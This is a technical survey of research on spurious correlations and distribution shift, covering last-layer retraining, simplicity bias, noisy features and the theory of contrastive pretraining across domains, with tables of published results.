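Coverage is how well the training inputs represent the test inputs, while a set of features is rich enough if some of them still predict the label after the shift. The experiments with random seeds separate the two. Every network saw the same data, so adding networks left coverage unchanged, but it raised accuracy on iNaturalist by up to 12 points. Tahir et al. (2025) make a similar distinction in *Features Are Fate*. They prove for a simple type of network that transfer helps when the original and new tasks use strongly overlapping sets of features, especially when data for the new task are scarce.

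The coverage account implies that the park service should pretrain on night photos. Under the richness account, several networks trained only on day photos could together do better at night if one of them happened to learn a feature that still works in the dark, such as outline. But no number of these networks would learn eye spacing in the flash, because no day photo shows it.

Extra features don't by themselves correct for biased fine-tuning data. If they predict the label as well as the background does, the last layer may spread its weight across both, but if the background predicts better, it will get most of the weight. In that case, a rich representation would help only after someone retrained the last layer on less biased data, and only if the network had still learned the core features during the biased training.

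## Are the right features learned even when training data reward the wrong ones?

Suppose 95% of the deer in the training photos stand on grass and 95% of the foxes stand on snow, and the classifier mistakes deer on snow for foxes. The network's features may contain too little information about the animal's body, or they may contain enough, but the last layer gives more weight to the background. We can tell which by fitting a new last layer to photos in which the background doesn't predict the animal. If the classifier then recognizes deer on snow, the information was already in the features.

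### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this test into a method called Deep Feature Reweighting. They define a group as a combination of a class and a spurious feature, such as deer on snow. The method has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the usual way.
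2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Balance a small held-out set by keeping every example from its smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a new last layer to the balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

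The balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 images, while the network supplies 2,048 features, so a last layer trained without the penalty can easily fit accidental patterns. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% after retraining with the penalty and 87.7% without it.

The table gives accuracy before and after retraining. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not.

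| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MNLI | Negation words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a group, such as a religion | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. They fall because the background helps to identify birds in that distribution and the new last layer relies on it less.

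The network could not have learned to recognize birds from the balanced images alone. When the researchers trained every layer from scratch on such a set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%. They also tested ordinary networks, with their original last layers, on birds against a plain gray background. A network trained on the usual biased images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test images and 93.7% on gray ones. For a network trained without any counterexamples, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. Both gray-background results were close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on gray backgrounds. A network's output score for a complete image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background could outweigh a bird that the network recognized well.

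*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to examine methods that reduce bias during training. Group DRO, one of the most effective, minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. On Waterbirds it reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training. Retraining the last layer of each model changed these figures to 89.9% for Group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training. Group DRO had therefore mainly improved how the last layer weighs the features, and its features were no better than those from ordinary training.

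### Learned from the biased data or inherited from pretraining

All the networks in the table started from pretrained weights, so their core features may have come from pretraining. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the procedure, leaving out one of the two stages. Izmailov and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MNLI with the language model BERT. The table shows worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer.

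| Source of the features | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then the biased data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| Pretraining only | 88.7% | 73.1% | 37.4% |
| Biased data only | 53.9% | 85.0% | 45.4% |

On Waterbirds, the network got most of the features it needed from pretraining. The training set has fewer than 5,000 images, too few to learn much about birds from scratch. ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, has classes for many of the same bird species. A large network pretrained on it scored 94.0% before training on any Waterbirds images and 94.3% afterward. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a method learns good features.

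CelebA gives better evidence that networks learn core features from biased data. Its training set has about 163,000 photos, and a network trained on them from scratch scored within a few points of a pretrained one. On MNLI, both pretraining and later training were needed. Before later training, the pretrained model scored only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes, but training worked much better when it started from that model than from random weights.

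Kirichenko and colleagues removed all the blond men from CelebA before training the features. With its original last layer, the network correctly classified only 21.7% of the worst group, but retraining that layer on a balanced set raised this to 89.0%. Since no man left in the training data was blond, gender was enough to classify the men. About a quarter of the women were blond, so the network still had to learn hair color to classify them correctly, and what it learned also worked for men.

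Better pretrained models generally had better core features. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, with different architectures and pretraining. After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with average accuracy. Before retraining, the relation was looser, and many of the Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% regardless of their average accuracy. One convolutional network reached 88.9% without retraining. Ghosal and colleagues had reported 89.3% for a vision transformer with similar pretraining, so the transformer's high accuracy probably came from its pretraining data rather than its design.

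Pretraining improves the features and retraining changes their weights, which helps explain why the two corrected largely different errors on satellite images.

### How a spurious feature slows learning

A network trained from scratch has to learn the core feature while the spurious one is already lowering the loss. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies this situation using inputs of n bits, each +1 or −1. The core feature is the product of c of these bits and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of s other bits and equals the label in a fraction λ of the training examples. Products of more bits take longer to learn, so c and s measure the features' complexity.

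At the start of training, and leaving out constants, the gradient toward the spurious feature exceeds the gradient toward the core feature by a factor of about:

(2λ − 1) · n^((c − s)/2)

With 30 bits, c = 4, s = 2 and λ = 0.9, this is 0.8 × 30 = 24. The network therefore learns the simpler feature first, even though the core feature predicts the label better.

Once it has done so, the core feature gets a weaker signal. The best prediction from the spurious feature alone gives a probability of λ to the label that it indicates. In logistic regression, an example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. That probability is 1 − λ for ordinary examples, which make up a share λ of the data, and λ for counterexamples, which make up the remaining 1 − λ. The average pull is:

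λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without a spurious feature, the model would start by giving each label a probability of ½, so the average pull would be ½. The spurious feature therefore multiplies the signal for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 when the features agree in 90% of examples, 0.19 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. The two terms in the sum are equal, so counterexamples supply half of the remaining signal, however rare they are.

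The calculation assumes that one part of the network has fully learned the spurious feature while the rest still outputs nearly zero. Experiments partly supported this picture. Most neurons specialized in one feature or the other, and with unlimited new examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at 99% agreement. With a limited training set, slower learning led to lower accuracy. When agreement was high, the neurons for the spurious feature remained after the network had learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining the last layer works mainly by reducing the weights on those neurons.

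The order in which a network learns features matters for methods that try to find counterexamples automatically. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains a network briefly, treats the examples it misclassifies as likely counterexamples, and gives them more weight in a second run. This works if the first network has learned only the spurious feature. In other datasets that Qiu and colleagues built, the two features were similarly complex and the network learned them at the same time, so its early mistakes did not reliably identify the counterexamples.

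LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved part of this account without assuming that the network splits into separate parts. In their model, the label depends on the core feature, which is whether two bits are equal, and a third, spurious bit usually matches the label. A two-layer network is trained with standard stochastic gradient descent on d-dimensional inputs, and the share of counterexamples shrinks faster than 1/log d. The network learns the spurious bit first, and its weights on the core feature stay small. After about as many examples as it would need to learn the rule if the third bit were uninformative, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on counterexamples.

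The theorem describes the network at that point in training, so it doesn't rule out that the network learns the core feature later. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that it does when the share of counterexamples stays fixed as d grows, though the network also keeps the spurious feature.

### When the spurious feature is never wrong

When λ = 1, the factor 4λ(1 − λ) is zero because the spurious feature makes the core feature redundant. Kirichenko and colleagues grouped images of handwritten digits into five classes, gave each class a typical color, and varied how strongly color correlated with class. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a small network trained from scratch.

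| Share of training images with their class's color | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on data with no correlation between color and class reached 94.5% accuracy. Retraining recovered nearly all of this accuracy when the correlation was 95%. When the correlation was 100%, the original classifier got every image in the worst group wrong, but retraining still recovered a surprising amount.

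Some of that recovery may not reflect learning about the core feature, because some of a network's many features will be informative about a new task by chance. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this effect with images made of two pictures, with the spurious feature on top and the core feature below. As a control, they trained a network on only the top halves, which showed the digits 0 and 1. They then fitted a new last layer on complete images and tested how well the network classified the bottom halves. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% when the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, and 61.4% when it showed a car or a truck.

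Networks trained on complete images with a perfect correlation reached about 99% on the 7s and 9s, so they had learned something about the bottom half although they could classify the training images without it. On cars and trucks, they did about as well as the control. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, the networks did better than the control on every version of the task and nearly matched networks trained on the core feature alone.

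In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) used four classes to show which information a network loses. In training, photos of cars and cats always appeared with one digit, and photos of trucks and dogs with another. The digit narrowed the label to two classes, so the network had to learn to tell cars from cats and trucks from dogs, but never had to tell cars from trucks or cats from dogs.

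The test set included every combination of digit and photo. When a dog appeared with the digit that had accompanied cats, the network classified it as a cat 99% of the time. The table shows how much retraining the last layer helped.

| | Correct class | Correctly a vehicle or an animal |
|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Retrained last layer | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Network trained on the photos without digits | 87.75% | 98.30% |

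Retraining closed about half of the gap in the first column. Among photos that the model correctly classified as vehicles or animals, the share it also assigned to the right specific class rose from 51% to 70%, compared with 89% for the network trained without digits. The features had lost much of the information that the digits already provided, but kept the information that the digits didn't provide. Du suggests that the missing information may have disappeared in the intermediate layers, where a new last layer can't recover it. A new last layer also did little for the language models that Behnia and colleagues pretrained on low-diversity text.

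### When the core feature is noisier

A core feature can also suffer when it predicts the training labels less reliably than the spurious feature does. This can happen if the people who label the photos make mistakes. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyze a two-layer linear network in which the label is the core signal plus noise of variance σ_c². In training, the spurious feature is the label plus noise of variance σ_s². At test time, it is only noise. The training loss is lowest when the weights on the two features add up to 1 and:

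weight on the core feature = σ_s² / (σ_c² + σ_s²)

So the model favors whichever feature has less noise. Suppose the core signal has variance 1 and the network must combine both features into a single number, which a new last layer can only rescale. The table gives the mean squared error after the best rescaling on test data.

| σ_c² | σ_s² | Weight on the core feature | Lowest possible test error | Error after retraining |
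|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.02 |

In the second row, restoring the core signal to full strength would mean multiplying the combined feature by 5. This would also multiply the leftover spurious noise by 5, so the best compromise recovers only 38% of the signal.

Ye and colleagues prove similar results for networks with more features and unlimited training data. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise and the network is trained long enough before retraining, the test error after retraining is at most (1 + σ_c²/σ_s²) times the lowest possible value. If the core noise is larger, the error stays above the lowest possible value by a factor that can grow with σ_c²/σ_s². Retraining is therefore close to ideal only if the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise.

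They tested the prediction on networks pretrained on ImageNet by flipping some of the training labels. They measured each network's worst-group accuracy with a new last layer, both before and after training on the biased data. In Waterbirds, the background disagrees with the label in 5% of training images. Training on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when no labels were flipped. It became harmful when they flipped 6% of the labels, and at 10% it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. In a version of CelebA where gender disagreed with hair color in 6% of cases, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but never became negative. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than the point where training becomes harmful.

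The remedy, Freeze then Train, fixes some of the pretrained features so that training on the labels cannot change them. Without using the labels, it finds the main directions in which the pretrained features vary across the training images, and it freezes a set of features for those directions. It then trains the remaining features in the usual way. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, freezing a quarter of the features raised worst-group accuracy, measured after retraining, from 87.6% to 92.4%. Freezing all of them gave 93.1%, so training the features on the noisy labels brought no benefit. With no flipped labels, ordinary training reached 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for freezing everything.

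### Training choices that change the features

Some training choices affect the last layer more than the features. Izmailov and colleagues found that weight decay improved CelebA's worst-group accuracy by about five points when they kept the original last layer. But after they retrained the last layer, the network trained without weight decay did best. On MNLI, very strong weight decay also damaged the features, and worst-group accuracy after retraining fell from 73.8% to 39.9%. Early stopping also helped some methods when they kept their original last layers, but it made little difference after retraining.

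Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that high learning rates make networks more robust to spurious correlations and increase their use of features that stay predictive. High learning rates may not suit pretrained models, however, since CLIP kept more of its effective robustness when Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it with a low learning rate.

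### What a successful probe shows

If a linear probe does well on every group, a weighted sum of the frozen features is enough to recover the label. The deployed classifier may still not use that information. With one choice of training settings, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained a Waterbirds network with a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%. Training a new last layer raised it to 88.0%.

The probe doesn't show where the information came from, so interpreting its result depends on the comparisons with pretrained networks and with networks trained only on the spurious feature. The probe can also do poorly even when the features contain the information, either because a weighted sum can't extract it or because the balanced set is too small for the probe to learn the right weights.

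Even when a probe finds the core feature, retraining the last layer may only partly change what the classifier relies on. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images whose shape and texture indicate different classes. An ordinary ImageNet network chose the class indicated by shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

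Retraining also requires knowing which spurious feature to balance and having examples in which that feature does not appear with its usual label. The park service could collect a few hundred photos of deer on snow and foxes on grass to reduce the classifier's reliance on the background. If all the photos were taken by day, the service could not use them to find out which features still work at night.

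## How does contrastive pretraining carry labels from one domain to another?

Suppose the park service has labeled day photos and thousands of unlabeled night photos. Contrastive pretraining may connect the two sets because it trains on both together without labels.

After the network learns to give similar features to two augmentations of the same image, the service trains a classifier on the features of its labeled day photos. The classifier's success on night photos depends on which images tend to have similar augmentations.

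### The augmentation graph

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen et al., 2021) represents these similarities as an augmentation graph. Its nodes are all the augmented images the data can produce. The weight of the edge between two nodes is the probability that a random original image yields both of them as its two augmentations. Two very different photos of deer may have no augmentation in common, but a chain of other deer photos can link them.

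The graph covers every image in the distribution, not only those in the training set. Two training images almost never share an exact augmentation, so a graph of the training set alone would have hardly any edges.

The paper introduces a version of contrastive training that is easy to analyze. If f(x) is the list of features for an augmented image x, the spectral contrastive loss is:

loss = −2 · average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

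Here x and x⁺ are augmentations of the same image, while x⁻ comes from an independently drawn image. The first term rewards similar features for x and x⁺, and the second penalizes any overlap between the features of x and x⁻. In experiments, this loss worked about as well as commonly used contrastive losses.

Let w(x, x′) be the weight of an edge, and let w(x) be the total weight of all edges at x, which is how often x appears as an augmentation. Apart from a constant, the loss equals:

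Σ w(x) · w(x′) · [w(x, x′) / (w(x) · w(x′)) − f(x)·f(x′)]²

The ratio inside the brackets is how often x and x′ occur as a pair, divided by how often they would by chance. Training pushes the product of two images' features toward this ratio. A network with only k features usually can't match every ratio. The closest fit uses the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of a matrix whose entries are the edge weights divided by √(w(x)·w(x′)). Each eigenvector assigns a number to every image, and those with large eigenvalues assign similar numbers to strongly linked images.

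HaoChen and colleagues proved that linear probing on these features works well if the classes form separate clusters in the graph. Let ε be the error rate of the best classifier that guesses an image's class from one augmentation. Suppose that however we divide the graph into m + 1 parts, at least one part sends a share φ or more of its edge weight to the others. With more than 2m features, the best linear probe then has an error of at most the order of ε/φ², ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, if ε = 0.01% and φ = 10%, then ε/φ² = 1%. This result concerns a single distribution, so it doesn't cover a classifier trained on day photos and tested on night photos.

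### Clocks and butterflies

Shen and colleagues extended the analysis to two domains. Their simplest example has a sketch and a photo of a clock, and a sketch and a photo of a butterfly. Only the sketches have labels. An augmentation can turn any of the four images into any other, because removing the colors may make a photo look like a sketch, and a very tight crop may make a clock hard to tell from a butterfly.

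Suppose that an augmentation changes nothing with probability 0.6, only the domain with probability 0.2, only the class with probability 0.15, and both with probability 0.05. The edge weight between the clock sketch and the clock photo is the probability that one original yields both. Averaging over the four possible originals gives:

(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.15) / 4 = 0.06375

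The same calculation gives 0.05 for two images that share only a domain and 0.03 for two that share neither class nor domain.

Because of the example's symmetry, the eigenvectors are four simple patterns of plus and minus signs. One pattern gives every image a plus. The class pattern gives clocks a plus and butterflies a minus, and the domain pattern gives sketches a plus and photos a minus. The mixed pattern gives a plus to the clock sketch and the butterfly photo, and a minus to the other two. Each eigenvalue depends only on how often an augmentation preserves the image's sign:

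eigenvalue = ¼ · (probability that the sign stays the same − probability that it flips)²

For the class pattern, the sign stays the same with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so its eigenvalue is ¼ × (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.09. The table also includes a second set of augmentations, which change nothing with probability 0.6, only the domain with probability 0.05, only the class with probability 0.25, and both with probability 0.1.

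| Pattern | Eigenvalue, first augmentations | Eigenvalue, second augmentations |
|---|---|---|
| All images alike | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Class | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| Domain | 0.0625 | 0.1225 |
| Mixed | 0.0225 | 0.04 |

A network with three features keeps the three patterns with the largest eigenvalues. With the first augmentations, it drops the mixed pattern. One of its remaining features is the same for every image, so only the other two matter:

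| Image | Domain feature | Class feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Butterfly sketch | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Clock photo | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Butterfly photo | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The two labeled sketches differ only in the class feature. A linear classifier that separates them with the widest possible margin uses only that feature, so it also classifies both photos correctly.

With the second augmentations, the network drops the class pattern and keeps the mixed one. The mixed feature is 0.4 for the clock sketch and −0.4 for the butterfly sketch, so the classifier learns that positive values mean "clock." But the feature is −0.4 for the clock photo and 0.4 for the butterfly photo, so the classifier gets both wrong. It does worse than guessing because these augmentations link the clock photo more strongly to the butterfly sketch than to the clock sketch.

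### From four images to many

Shen and colleagues proved a similar result for r classes with n images of each class in each domain. They used a stochastic block model, a random graph in which each pair of images has an edge with a probability that depends only on what the two images share. This probability is ρ if they share both class and domain, α if they share only the class, β if they share only the domain, and γ if they share neither. The theorem requires:

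ρ > α, ρ > β, α > γ and β > γ

The network has r + 1 features, and the last layer is a linear classifier trained on labeled source images, with a penalty of strength η on large weights. If η is small enough and n is at least of the order of r/(min(α, β) − γ)², then with a probability of at least 0.999:

target error ≤ constant · (a polynomial in r) / (η⁴ · (min(α, β) − γ)² · n)

The error therefore approaches zero as the number of images grows. If the gap between min(α, β) and γ halves, the same bound requires four times as many images. The result also holds for more than two domains, so a single pretrained model can carry labels to several of them.

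Another example by Shen and colleagues shows how labels can reach images with no direct link to a labeled one. It has two labeled source images and six unlabeled target images. Augmenting the labeled images can produce only four of the target images. A classifier trained on these augmentations may get the other two wrong, for an error of one third, because its training data contains no information about them. Contrastive pretraining also uses the links among the target images, and it reaches zero error if links within a class are strong enough compared with links between classes.

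### Why the domains stay apart

Many methods for adapting a model to a new domain are designed to remove information about the domain from the features. In domain-adversarial training, for example, a network learns to classify the source images while making it hard for a second classifier to tell the domains apart. The Ben-David bound on target error motivates this approach because the bound grows with the divergence between the source and target distributions.

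Contrastive pretraining does not train the network to discard domain information. Augmentations usually preserve an image's domain, so the domain pattern has a large eigenvalue and the learned features retain it. In the block model, Shen and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can identify the domain from these features with error that also shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Labels still transfer because class and domain lie along different directions, and a classifier trained on a single domain gains nothing by using the domain direction.

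Trained networks show the same pattern. Shen and colleagues used DomainNet, a collection of sketches, paintings, photos and clip art. A classifier using features from SwAV, a contrastive method, misidentified which of two domains an image came from about 8% of the time, compared with 14% for features from domain-adversarial training.

They also compared the directions that different linear classifiers used in SwAV's feature space. For the same class in two domains, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 on DomainNet and 0.40 on Living-17, an animal dataset in which source and target contain different types of each animal. Class and domain directions had a similarity below 0.02, which is about what two random directions would have in the 2,048-dimensional feature space of a standard ResNet-50.

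### Accuracy on new domains

The table compares target accuracy for different training methods. Entity-30 resembles Living-17 but covers a wider range of objects. The adaptation methods are domain-adversarial training and training on the model's own predictions for target images.

| Training | DomainNet, average of 12 pairs | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled source images only | 37.7% | 63.3% | 52.5% |
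| Better of the two adaptation methods | 45.8% | 75.5% | 58.9% |
| Contrastive pretraining on source and target | 44.9% | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| Contrastive pretraining with extra domains | 51.7% | 82.0% | 65.9% |

Contrastive pretraining worked about as well as methods designed for adapting to new domains. Adding unlabeled images from related domains raised accuracy by another 4 to 7 points. The extra domains could provide further links between source and target, but they also add images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links.

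Shen and colleagues also pretrained on each domain separately. On Living-17, pretraining on source images alone gave 62.7% accuracy, compared with 70.4% for target images alone and 75.1% for both. On Entity-30, accuracy was 52.3%, 60.3% and 62.0%, respectively. Pretraining on source images alone brought no benefit over training from scratch. Most of the gain came from including target images in the pretraining data, as the coverage account also predicts. The further gain from using both domains may come from links between them, or from the larger amount of data.

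### Measuring connectivity

Nobody can compute the augmentation graph of real photos, so Shen and colleagues estimated its connectivities indirectly. To estimate α for clocks, for example, they trained a classifier to distinguish augmented clock photos from augmented clock sketches and used its test error, because the more two groups overlap, the harder they are to tell apart.

The estimates satisfied the theorem's requirement that α and β exceed γ on both Living-17 and DomainNet, but sometimes only narrowly. For photos and sketches in DomainNet, the average error was 21.5% when the two groups shared a class and 20.5% when they shared neither class nor domain. The classifiers had few training images, so they probably made many mistakes even on groups with little overlap. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP to make the same distinctions, the errors fell to a few percent. The requirement still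 held, but the order of α and β reversed on DomainNet.

They then tested whether the estimates could explain accuracy on the 12 DomainNet pairs, each with one domain as the source and another as the target. Some target domains are harder than others, so they measured the improvement over the worst source for the same target. They fitted:

target accuracy ≈ (α/γ)^14.9 · (β/γ)^2.7

The fit had an R² of 0.78. The R² was 0.79 and 0.60 for two other contrastive methods, but averaged only 0.21 for the adaptation methods. Connectivity therefore seems to matter specifically for contrastive pretraining.

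This is still a two-parameter fit to 12 points, not a prediction of new results. The exponents are also very large because the estimated ratios vary so little, with α/γ ranging only from about 1.04 to 1.20 across the six combinations of domains. A 10% error in that ratio would change the predicted value by a factor of about four.

An experiment that changed the pretraining data provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the source from the target domain in Living-17, then pretrained only on the images it classified most confidently. This removed images that could plausibly belong to either domain and so might link the two. Across five subset sizes, target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size. Keeping the images the classifier was least confident about also worked better than keeping those it was most confident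 about. The experiment used only the four of the 17 classes whose domains were easiest to tell apart, and the pruned sets may also have been less varied in other ways.

### A weaker condition

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) relax the condition in *Beyond Separability*, requiring only that target images have stronger links to source images of their own class than to source images of other classes. In the block model's notation, α must exceed γ by a large enough factor, but β, the strength of links between different classes in the same domain, no longer has to exceed γ.

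The four-image example shows why. Suppose the network has enough features to match the graph exactly, and the classifier compares a photo's features with those of each sketch. The clock photo's score for "clock" minus its score for "butterfly" is then proportional to:

connectivity with the clock sketch − connectivity with the butterfly sketch = α − γ

This expression doesn't include β. With the first augmentations, it is 0.06375 − 0.03 = 0.03375, so the classifier is correct. With the second, it is 0.0275 − 0.03625 = −0.00875, so the classifier is wrong.

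Shen and colleagues found that transfer also works when class and domain swap roles. A classifier can learn to tell dogs from cats in photos and apply this to sketches, or learn to tell photos from sketches using dogs and apply that to cats. An earlier theory required links across domains to be stronger than links across classes. That requirement can't hold in both cases, but the weaker condition can.

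The paper has two versions of the condition. In the stricter one, the share of every target image's edge weight that goes to its own class in the source domain must be much larger than the share that goes to any other source class; a factor of eight is enough. The second version compares only the averages for each class, but it also requires each class within a domain to be well connected internally. Without that requirement, a few night photos of deer could be cut off from the rest, and no labels would reach them.

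Real networks have too few features to match the whole graph, so the proof uses a modified classifier. It averages the source features of each class, then gives more weight to directions in which the features vary strongly. This approximates a random walk of t steps on the graph. A walk from a night photo of a deer should be more likely to end at a day photo of a deer than at one of a fox. More steps reduce the error from having too few features, but after too many steps the walk no longer reflects where it started.

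| Last layer on the same pretrained features | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 54.7% | 46.4% |
| Class averages, t = 1 | 67.4% | 62.3% |
| Class averages, t = 2 | 72.0% | 65.1% |

The simple averages (t = 1) were less accurate than the ordinary probe on the source domain but at least 12 points more accurate on the target domain. So the features contained information that the ordinary probe didn't use well. The theorem covers only the modified classifier, so it doesn't guarantee good results from ordinary linear probing or fine-tuning.

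### When augmentations link the wrong images

In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) found that contrastive pretraining raised accuracy at unseen hospitals from 65.2% to 91.4% on the tissue images of Camelyon17. On the wildlife photos of iWildCam, it raised out-of-distribution macro F1 only from 30.4 to 31.2 out of 100. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species, then averages the results across species.

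They estimated connectivity the way Shen and colleagues did. The table also includes AstroClassification, in which a model identifies objects in the sky from changes in their brightness. Only nearby objects have labels, while most test objects are far away.

| Dataset | α (same class) | β (same domain) | γ (neither) | OOD gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.8 points |
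| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 | 26.2 points |
| AstroClassification | 0.287 | 0.159 | 0.097 | 6.6 points |

Only iWildCam violates Shen and colleagues' condition, because its γ is larger than its β. Qu and Xie point out that this is consistent with the small gain. But γ exceeds β by only 0.005 on average over 15 pairs of groups, and *Beyond Separability* suggests that β need not exceed γ.

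The ratio α/γ is about 1.5 for iWildCam and 1.05 for Camelyon17, so the ratio would predict a larger gain on iWildCam. AstroClassification has the highest ratio, about 3, but gained much less than Camelyon17. All three datasets satisfy α > γ, but none reaches the factor of eight that suffices for the stricter theorem.

The models were pretrained differently, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The Camelyon17 model was pretrained on unlabeled images from Camelyon17 itself, while the iWildCam model was pretrained on ImageNet, so better coverage in pretraining could explain the larger gain on Camelyon17. The AstroClassification model was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of its input, which is related to contrastive pretraining but not the same. The small gain on iWildCam is also hard to reconcile with Ramanujan and colleagues' finding that ImageNet pretraining made models much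 more robust on this dataset.

Qu and Xie's remedy is to keep general-purpose augmentations for pretraining but fine-tune with ones designed for the particular shift. For iWildCam, they cut out the animal and pasted it onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species. For Camelyon17, they varied the colors of the tissue stain, which differ between hospitals. For AstroClassification, they simulated how a nearby object would look from farther away.

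| Training | iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | Camelyon17, OOD accuracy | AstroClassification, OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 30.4 | 65.2% | 61.3% |
| Pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2 | 91.4% | 67.8% |
| From scratch with targeted augmentations | 36.1 | 90.5% | 67.5% |
| Pretraining, then targeted augmentations | 36.9 | 94.9% | 79.9% |

On iWildCam, nearly all the improvement came from the targeted augmentations. On AstroClassification, pretraining and targeted augmentations each added about 6 points alone, and the two together added 19.

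A modified version of the example with six target images suggests how pretraining and targeted augmentation can complement each other. General-purpose augmentations link each labeled image to target images of the wrong class, so the model misclassifies all six target images after ordinary fine-tuning. A targeted augmentation turns the two labeled images into two of the target images. A model trained from scratch with this augmentation can still misclassify the other four, because no augmentation of a labeled image produces them. Adding pretraining spreads the labels from the first two target images to the other four, and the error falls to zero.

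Whether pretraining helps depends on more than the dataset. Qu and Xie also fine-tuned a large CLIP model on iWildCam and reached an OOD score of 42.8, or 44.2 with targeted augmentations. The same network trained from scratch scored only 7.8, though large vision transformers generally do poorly without pretraining.

### What the graph leaves out

The graph describes the data and augmentations, but not the network. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) argues that this omission can make the theory uninformative. An inductive bias is a tendency of a network or training method to learn some functions more readily than others.

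In the paper's main example, each input is a list of bits, each equal to +1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first few. An augmentation leaves those bits unchanged and multiplies all the others by the same random number between 0 and 1. This should teach a network to ignore the irrelevant bits. But multiplying a bit by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so every augmentation still determines the original input. No two inputs share an augmentation, so the graph has no edges between augmentations of different inputs.

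| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal features | 4.939 | 100% |
| Spurious features | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear features | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The ideal and spurious features have the same loss, so any guarantee based only on the loss and the augmentations applies equally to both. Linear features have the highest loss but nearly perfect accuracy. If a linear feature gives weight to the irrelevant bits, its value changes when they shrink, so a linear model must ignore those bits to give all augmentations of an input the same features. A more flexible network can recover the signs of the irrelevant bits and use them to tell inputs apart.

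HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, responded by adding the network to the theory. They consider only clusters that the network can implement, meaning that it can output 1 on the cluster and 0 everywhere else. The graph may contain many more clusters, but they don't matter if the network can't separate them.

Suppose there are m such clusters, the network can't split any of them further, and each has only one label. Let a be the probability that two augmentations of one input fall into different clusters. Let b measure how strongly each cluster holds together for this type of network. With m features, some linear last layer has a squared error of at most:

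(a/b) · (size of the largest cluster) / (size of the smallest cluster − a)

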